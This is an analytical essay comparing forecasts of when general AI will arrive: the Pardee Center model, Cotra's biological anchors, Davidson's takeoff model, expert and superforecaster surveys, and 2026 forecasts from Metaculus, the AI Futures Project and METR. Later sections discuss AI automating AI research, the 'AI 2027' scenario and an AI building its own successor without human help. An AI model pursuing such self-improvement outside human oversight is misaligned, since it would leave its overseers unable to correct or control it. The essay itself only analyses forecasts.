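Robotics gets a starting score of 1 in the table of benchmarks and in the text, but 2 in the heading just above that text. This may be a typing error, but it affects the date for robotics. An index that rises from 1 to nearly 10 in 35 years grows by about 6.6% a year. At that rate, starting at 2 would make robotics ready about 11 years sooner, by about 2040. The forecast would still not meet the full rule then, because language would remain unfinished until about 2050.

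### Does agreement with experts support the date?

Scott and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasts, including several expert surveys, and conclude that the model is "generally in line" with them. Most of the surveys they list put even odds on general AI somewhere between 2040 and 2050. (They describe the whole list as Delphi studies, although one entry is Kurzweil's personal forecast from his 2005 book.)

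Scott and colleagues chose the growth rates by judgement, so the model and the surveys aren't two independent methods that reached the same decade. They call the surveys the best available estimates of when general AI might come, and a modeller who believes that will naturally suspect the settings if a first attempt gives 2025 or 2110. Nothing in the paper indicates that they adjusted the rates to match the surveys, but they could have done so without intending to. The agreement shows that the model can reproduce the expert opinion of its time, which is weak evidence that the opinion was right.

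The model and the survey also agree poorly on superintelligence. The paper reports that Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of general AI. In the Current Path scenario, superintelligence arrives about 50 years after a machine with an IQ of 60, and at least 40 years after one with average human intelligence.

### Why build such a model at all?

Scott and colleagues don't claim much precision. They acknowledge "vast uncertainty" about the pace of AI, note that there is no standard data on its progress, and describe their six categories as incomplete and overlapping. They also write that no model can capture the evolution of AI accurately. The Pardee Center's *Pardee Explores Methods for Forecasting Artificial Intelligence*, a notice announcing the paper, calls it "exploratory". The Current Path assumes no major paradigm shift, which is a large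 assumption in a field where deep learning had raised several of the scores within a decade.

Their best argument for the model is that users can change it. Two settings let users speed up or slow down the narrow technologies and machine IQ by up to 1,000%. IAMC's *Policy* adds that users can change the starting values and every other parameter in IFs. Someone who thinks reasoning grows by 15% a year can work out that it reaches 5 in about 2026, then decide whether general AI has to wait for robots. Two people who disagree about the date can find out whether they differ on reasoning, robots or the rule. Khan doesn't explain the date of 2035, so readers can't examine it in this way.

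Readers can discover that the date and the rule conflict only because Scott and colleagues published both. The range of 2040 to 2050 could circulate without the rest of what they published, and it would then look like the output of a large model of the world economy, although it depends on a handful of hand-picked numbers.

A model like this is most useful if someone keeps its scores up to date, but there is little sign that anyone has. Scott and colleagues' journal version, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022, unrelated to Khan's article of the same title), still dated general AI to 2040–2050 and superintelligence to near the end of the century. It kept the 2015 scores of 2 for language and the Internet of Things, and still cited the 2016 contest to support the language score. The 2017 forecast used IFs version 7.29, and the Pardee Center's *Access International Futures* now lists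 version 8.28, from July 2024, as the latest public desktop release. The main additions described in the Center's *IFs Resources* are in education, health, infrastructure, water and governance. Neither page mentions a revision of the AI indices, although a small one might not appear there.

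## Why did a forecast based on computing power also give 2050?

Unlike the Pardee Center, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes to train a model. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation an extremely capable model would need and when somebody could pay for it. Her median estimate was about 2050.

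"TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, Cotra's target is a single model that would have this effect when run in many copies. Such a model could fall short of general AI, because Cotra allows for people to make up for its weaknesses as long as the two together have a large enough effect.

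Epoch AI concentrates on computation partly because many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more computing power. Models had also improved predictably as their training runs grew. The forecast estimates when a training run for transformative AI would become affordable, and a developer would still have to carry it out.

### How much computation would it take?

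Cotra used the human brain as a reference because it shows that general intelligence is possible. She put its speed at around 10^15 FLOP per second, and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much because the designs of 2020 were less efficient. That gives the cost of running the model. To get the cost of training it, she used a formula that amounts to

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points.

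A second of experience is the data a person takes in during one second. The number of data points rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Cotra expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Cotra was most uncertain about the middle term, the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that learns to plan a career might not get any for years. She considered short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. For the short horizon, 10^16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds × about 30 trillion data points gives roughly 10^31 FLOP.

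Real training would probably mix horizons, and the computing power needed depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. An 80% share gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives an average of 4.4 years and requires about 150,000 times as much computing power.

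Cotra also considered three other reference points and weighted all of them by how plausible she found them.

| Reference point | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
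| Brain-like network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Computation in all of animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | No estimate | 10% |

A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10^24 operations. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading and was far from transformative. She then further reduced the probability of very low requirements, reasoning that some rich company would probably have built a transformative model already if it took so little computing power.

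To estimate how much computation evolution used, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, running at 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP. She spent the least time on this estimate and thought that engineers could probably do better than evolution.

Evolution found compact instructions for growing a brain, and under the genome hypothesis engineers might only need to search for something similarly small. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact model. Mouse genomes are about the same size, so by the same reasoning a mouse-like model that quickly learns new games should have cost about $2.25 million to train. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this way.

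### When could anyone afford it?

The second half of the forecast has three factors:

affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain.

The algorithmic gain is how much more a FLOP can accomplish with better methods than it did in 2020. Unlike the technologies in the roadmaps, these three factors can reasonably be multiplied, because a developer can spend more money on cheaper chips and run better software on them.

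Under Cotra's main assumptions, as reported by Epoch AI, spending doubles every two years after 2025, until one training run costs 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after a millionfold drop. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the reference point. Until these limits are reached, the computation available for a training run, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year.

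To see how a growth rate becomes a date, suppose that developers in 2025 can afford 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and need 3 × 10^34. (The first number is made up, and the second is Cotra's median for a medium horizon.) The gap is eight orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 million. The time to close it is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth).

The gap closes in about 17 years if growth is threefold a year, in about seven if it is 15-fold, and in about 20 at Cotra's rate of 2.5-fold. But if spending reaches its ceiling after 15 years and then grows by only 3% a year, overall growth drops to 1.8-fold a year and the gap closes after 23 years, in 2048.

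This simplified version gets close to her result without her full set of probabilities. Epoch AI reports that her model gave an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model gave too much probability to very early dates because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it gave too little to late ones, since researchers would by then have found other routes to transformative AI. For the model, she also assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century if it needed more computation than evolution had used.

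### The first revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Progress had been faster than she expected, and she thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough. Part of the ten-year change also came from her using a less demanding definition of "transformative".

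Cotra's new forecast raises the probability of TAI by 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040 but by only ten in the following decade. This implies a 20% chance of TAI arriving by 2050 if it hasn't arrived by 2040. A reader commenting on the *Two-year update* thought this slowdown too sharp, even if growth in computing power levelled off. Another reader pointed out that the main study behind her algorithm forecast had found efficiency doubling every 16 months, much faster than the two and a half years she used.

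In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research. He defines general AI as one system, or many working together, that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. As AI automates more research, software and chips improve faster and the economy grows, which pays for larger training runs. Those runs produce AI that can automate more research. The futurist roadmaps describe a similar loop, but Davidson calculates how strong the effect might be.

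Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, that increase takes about eight years. A more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks raised the time to 12 years, and including AI's automation of research and other work cut it to five. When he also allowed for uncertainty in his inputs, the median was three years, with a 10% chance of more than 12.

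Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required, but his median date for general AI was 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for her model. Besides including automated research, he assumed a higher ceiling on spending and that developers could compensate for a weaker model by running it on enormous amounts of computing power. He also expected superintelligence less than a year after general AI, compared with about half a century in the Pardee Center's model.

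### Which input was wrong?

By February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander thought that Cotra's framework had held up well but that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) credits her with roughly anticipating the data-centre boom and the smooth gains from larger training runs. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's later data.

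The worst error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected better methods to increase what each FLOP could achieve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI put the increase at 200%, a tripling each year. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold improvement and the second about 59,000-fold.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source, a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, measured how much the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen. She assumed a slower rate of improvement in her model, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities of a transformative model. Alexander explains that later research suggested the opposite, because researchers had already made most of the easy gains on tasks like AlexNet's, while harder tasks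 at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement.

Most of the error came from relying on an old image-recognition task, and only a small part from her decision to slow the rate. Even a doubling every 16 months is about 68% a year, far below 200%.

Alexander reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. (He also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computing power, so one of the two figures may be an error.) A gap of eight orders of magnitude closes in about 14 years at 3.6-fold growth and about eight years at 10.7-fold. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, raises growth to 8.3-fold and closes the gap in about nine years. This supports Alexander's view that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast close to current expectations.

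When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Alexander notes that this matches the current mood, but that is weak evidence for the date. The later data can show that the growth rates were wrong, but the 2030 date also depends on Cotra's estimates of the required computation, which those data can't confirm.

Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of an arrival that early. Some of this overconfidence came from how she handled growth rates. She used wide ranges for the computation needed, but Alexander quotes the researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointing out that she used single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. A small error in a growth rate compounds every year, so those inputs needed ranges at least as much.

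### Can the brain tell engineers how much computation they need?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method in 2021. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) describes the dispute. Yudkowsky doubted that any of the reference points had much to do with how people would build general AI, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky predicts that even two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish a biological estimate putting general AI 30 years away.

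The nematodes illustrate his first point. The number of worms that lived during evolution depended on how much food and space they had, and it is hard to see why the computing power needed to train an AI should depend on that. Averaging this estimate with five others doesn't help unless each has some connection to the true requirement, because averaging can cancel random errors but can't correct estimates of the wrong quantity.

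Alexander responds that the high and low estimates roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-like network with a medium horizon barely changes the forecast. But this doesn't show that the medium horizon is right. In the simplified calculation above, a short horizon gives about 2037 and a long one about 2062, instead of 2048. The choice matters less if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, because growing by three and a half orders of magnitude then takes only three or four years.

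The best defence of the brain comparison is that similar comparisons seem to work for other technologies. Cotra cites a brief investigation in which Paul Christiano compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If those gaps are fairly consistent across technologies, the brain is at least a rough guide to what a machine will need.

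A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) defends the method as the worst way to predict AI timelines "except all those other approaches", but admits that the evidence for consistent gaps is "very small and fragile". It would help to compare more inventions, fix in advance which properties to compare, and check whether the gaps were similar in 1950 or 2000. Without such checks, the brain comparison deserves much less confidence than the measured trends.

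In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of the method, as a bound on when general AI will arrive rather than a precise forecast. If brute-force training would become affordable by about 2050, researchers who find a cheaper method could build general AI earlier, so its arrival in 2030 wouldn't refute the model. The bound is soft, however, because Cotra gave a 10% chance that even as much computation as evolution used wouldn't be enough.

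Yudkowsky expected general AI to arrive earlier, either because existing methods would produce results sooner than Cotra thought or because somebody would find better ones. Alexander concludes that existing methods did produce results sooner, and that no new paradigm had overturned the trends by early 2026. Around 2024, developers began to get much better results by letting models compute for longer while answering, but Alexander considers this change too small to count as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Cotra's model nevertheless left out this route to better AI, because her formula counts only the computation used in training.

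### Where are the sensors?

Cotra's model and the Pardee Center's give the same date but have few causes in common. In Cotra's model, specialised chips matter because they provide more FLOP per dollar, and supercomputers matter because developers spend money on them. The model has no term for connected devices or sensors, and a robot's sense of touch does not affect the date. It would give the same year even if nobody built the smart cities that the Pardee Center's model requires. The two models therefore offer little support for each other, and neither supports the claim that general AI will come from all of these technologies advancing together.

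Sensors could still matter as a source of data, which Cotra and Davidson treat too simply. Cotra includes the computing power needed to process each data point but assumes that developers can get as many as they need. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy lists the lack of a separate term for data as a limitation. A commenter on the *Two-year update* compared Cotra's median requirement of 22 trillion data points with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text. That gap is consistent with Webb and Jordan's argument that AI will need data from new devices. But the same commenter suggests audio, video and human feedback as other sources, and developers can get much of that without new sensors.

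## What year do experts and forecasters give?

Cotra and the Pardee Center each built a model to estimate a date. Research groups more often ask people who know the field for their estimates. They have run at least seven such surveys since 2011, and the central dates range from 2040 to 2061.

The earliest of these surveys polled people at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence in Oxford. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has since asked published AI researchers the same question four times. The wording hardly changed between 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The group collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

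| Survey | Who answered | What they had to date | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2011 | People at the conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
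| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 AI researchers | Machines that do over 90% of work tasks better than the median worker | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2060 (first published as 2059) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,714 got this question | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2042 |

Writers quote Müller and Bostrom's result as either 2040 or 2040–2050, and both are right. The median of all 170 answers is 2040, largely because the biggest group, people at two conferences on general AI, gave the earliest dates. That group's median was 2040, compared with 2048 among people at a conference on the theory of AI and 2050 among both members of the Greek association for AI and the most-cited authors in the field. In their summary, Müller and Bostrom give "around 2040–2050", which covers all four groups'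 medians.

The AI Impacts date barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The natural explanation is that researchers changed their minds, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The wording can't explain the shift. AI Impacts also invited authors from six conferences and journals in 2023 instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

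Researchers now expected machines to be able to do everything much sooner, but their forecasts for specific tasks changed little. Respondents in both years forecast dates for 32 tasks, and on average those dates moved only one year earlier, with eleven moving later. Respondents already expected nearly all the tasks within about ten years, which left less room for a large shift. Still, many people seem to answer the general question from an overall impression of the field, which can change quickly.

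The dates also don't closely match how demanding the definitions are. Zhang and colleagues used an easier definition than AI Impacts, since machines could fail at almost a tenth of work tasks and still meet it, but their date of 2060 was practically the same as those from the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys.

### Tasks or occupations?

In 2023, the pooled date for AI being able to do every task was 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of the two questions, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations, so a difference between the groups can't explain the 69-year gap. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and over 60 years in 2016. Both dates had moved earlier by the end of 2024, but Portfolio reports that the occupation date was still 2098, 56 years after the task date.

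Respondents who read "occupations" seem more likely to have estimated a date for the hardest job they knew, often one close to their own, than to have pictured physical work. People who read "every task" may never have pictured a hard case. Grace and colleagues also asked the second group to name a job that would be among the last that machines could take over, and few of the popular answers had much to do with manual work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and doctors and other health practitioners with 56.

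Some respondents probably also took the question to be about adoption, despite its wording. Even Sarma and colleagues, who are researchers at RAND, misread it this way when they described the later date as a measure that includes economic deployment.

The answers also depend on whether people give a year or a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) lists the median response to each version of the question, using the raw data from 2023.

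| | Median answer when asked for a year | Median answer when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance in 20 years | 50% chance within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 50% chance in 70 years | 10% chance within 50 years |

These four answers are to roughly the same question, from random samples of the same group of researchers. The first gives a 50% chance by 2043, while the last implies that the chance won't reach 50% until long after 2073. Any single year quoted from this survey is either one cell in the table or an average of several.

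### Turning thousands of answers into one year

A combined forecast also depends on which average is used. If five researchers put the chance of general AI by 2050 at 0%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 95%, the mean is 40% and the median is 10%. Both are valid, but general AI by 2050 sounds like a serious possibility at 40% and a remote one at 10%.

AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year, as in the first calculation. Averaging the years instead would make no sense, because a few respondents gave such large numbers that the mean time to a 50% chance of automating every occupation is 784,000 years. Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether taken across years or across probabilities, but has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

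AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though, and the pooled result hardly changed when Adamczewski tried several other curves, including one that always passes through all three points.

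The largest change comes from combining the two questions. Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two wordings of the same question, gives them equal weight, takes medians and arrives at 2073. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual method gives a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110 for tasks, but doesn't reach 80% until 2843 for occupations.

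Adamczewski combines the questions partly because writers tend to quote only one of them. Of 20 publications that cited the survey, seven reported a date. Six of those gave the date for tasks alone, and none gave the date for occupations alone. This criticism is fair and applies to most popular articles that say "experts expect AGI by 2047". The combined date is harder to defend, because if one wording misled respondents, including the answers to it makes the forecast worse, and nobody knows which wording that would be.

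A pooled date also hides how much researchers disagree. In the combined data, a quarter put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For occupations late in the century, answers cluster near zero and near certainty, with few in between, so a pooled forecast of 50% matches almost no one's opinion. Researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

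### Who answers?

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, and about 10% did in 2024. If people who expect general AI soon are more likely to answer, the published forecast will be too early.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants so that people without strong opinions would also have a reason to answer. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. People who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond, but only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

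Most of this defence concerns a different result, the median estimate of a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. That estimate drew criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave 5%. This is reassuring about the risk estimate, but it doesn't show that those respondents gave the same dates as the others.

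The known biases mostly make the forecast dates too late. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to master every task 11 years sooner than everyone else did, and they were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond. But even if they made up half of the researchers AI Impacts invited, a rough correction would make the date only about a year earlier.

A possible shortage of company researchers in the sample may matter more. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading AI companies publish less than they used to. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few of these companies' employees. Those employees may well give earlier dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August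 and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Company researchers are worth listening to because they see unreleased systems, but they may be biased, since they chose to work where people believe in rapid progress and many have a financial interest in it.

A simpler problem with the 2042 date is that the researchers who gave it had not seen any of the systems released in 2025 or 2026.

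### The 2026 expert panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI system would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Both dates assume that most of the panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely, so multiplying each of the experts' probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

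| By the end of | Chance, if the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | about 62% (read off a straight line between 2050 and 2065) | about 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chances are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of recognition before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%. Assuming it does happen by then, they put the chance that it happens by 2050 at 80%, 20% and 50%, respectively. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances are 76%, 16% and 25%, and the median of those is 25%. Getting the true figure would require multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

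One objection to asking panelists what their fellow panelists will agree on is that they have to forecast one another's opinions as well as the technology. Someone who is sure that general AI will exist by 2035 might answer 2045, because colleagues could spend ten years arguing about whether it counts. The panel may also raise its standards as machines improve, or its membership may change.

By late 2026, opinion was divided on whether general AI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews online poll of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, held in the first nine days of October. Cybernews defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% of respondents thought it already existed.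 The poll is small and its definition is looser than the institute's, but it gives an idea of how long a majority might take to form after the first people are convinced.

The institute's approach has the advantage that its panel can eventually settle the question, whereas nobody has said who would check whether AI can do "every task better and more cheaply".

This panel gave a later date than the researchers AI Impacts had questioned in December 2024, which is odd because the panel had seen 16 more months of progress. Its definition was also easier to meet in one important respect, since it requires no physical skills, while "every task" presumably includes physical work such as plumbing. Taken literally, the panel's definition should be met first. The wait for recognition may explain some of the difference, and the panel's membership may explain some too. The difference is another sign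 that people's answers depend on much besides the definition they are given.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more. This is a reason to suspect that a forecast of 2050 is too late, though accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence of accuracy over 25 years.

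### Forecasts for this decade

Other forecasters expect general AI much sooner. The website Metaculus pools forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates have shrunk from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for questions that require some skill in robotics. In late July 2026, the site listed forecasts of August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Sarma and colleagues also note that, in early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected general AI within one to four years.

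Surveys, Metaculus and models have all shifted towards earlier dates, but these methods aren't very independent. Survey respondents, Metaculus contributors and modelers all watched the same products come out, and many of them read each other's forecasts. Their agreement shows that those products impressed nearly everyone, which is some evidence for earlier dates, but less than several separate lines of reasoning would provide.

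The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes some of the earliest dates and updates them every few months. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. The group mostly forecasts steps on the way to general AI. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A later step is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

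The group used to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the length of programming task that AI can complete. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had become unhappy with this method because nobody knows how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend will keep speeding up, and the forecast date can change enormously depending on which view is used.

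They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. As a made-up example, suppose uplift is 1.5 today, the remainder doubles every six months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 5. The remainder has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. If it doubles only once a year, this takes three years. The new method at least measures something close to what the group wants to know, but it still depends on a trend that nobody has observed for long and on a guess about what uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder.

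In that August update, the group's dates moved only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and is its most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Twelve weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all thought one would probably arrive during 2027.

A single report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had changed their minds. METR had sent four researchers to spend 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8), which put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027*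 scenario.

METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. By the same arithmetic, AI's own contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. Ten years of ordinary progress would then take just over eight years at the low end and just over four at the high end. Outsiders can't narrow the range much, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it would help competitors. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complains that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions but found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

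Ajeya Cotra, whose model once gave 2050, now works at METR. Mother Jones quotes her saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She was describing the result of a simple extrapolation, and she also called for far more and better evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts lean in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and asks why anyone needed METR's visit to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting about themselves for months.

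| Forecaster | When | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | General AI | 22% say it exists, and another 24% expect it within two years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
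| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 |

### Why do some expect it so soon?

Most of the early dates depend on the feedback loop in Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI speeds up research into better AI. By 2026 forecasters also had some related measurements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects several signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a model called Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though there are reasons to think this estimate was too high. In a comparison by Anthropic, the same model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power spent on running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's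 founders, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

These numbers come from companies that sell the systems, and some are employees' opinions of their own productivity. Forecasters outside the companies had been much more cautious. In an August 2025 survey that METR published, experts and superforecasters gave only an 8–20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

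*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives good general reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. The work happens almost entirely on computers. Much of it has clear measures of success, so a system can check whether it has done well. A company that automates it gains a large advantage over its rivals, and already has detailed records of how its researchers work.

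But most of these reasons don't apply to other jobs. A nurse's work isn't digital and has few clear measures of success, and AI companies have no records of how nurses do it. The better these reasons explain why AI research would be automated first, the less we can infer from its automation about other jobs. Predicting general AI soon after a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 requires assuming that the automated researchers will quickly solve the problems that made other work harder to automate, which they might. thezvi treats an AI that can do every digital task as a separate milestone, and even that milestone leaves out physical work.

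### Why do others expect it later?

The systems of 2026 still had weaknesses in the work they were supposed to take over. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Systems that do well on tests also don't always make people more productive. This casts doubt on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which relied on scores from well-specified tests.

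Many researchers also think that current methods are missing something, but this doesn't always mean that they expect a long wait. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of respondents thought that general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26% that current methods might be enough and 19% that they are enough. About 66% of the same respondents thought that general AI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore hold both views, presumably because they expect the breakthrough soon.

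The strongest argument for a later date may be that the stricter definitions demand so much. A machine that does 95% of a lawyer's work very well doesn't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition if it fails at the rest of the job, or at some other office occupation. The last 5% of each job could take much longer to automate than the first 95%. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything that forecasters who give early dates report about coding and research, and still give a date in the 2040s.

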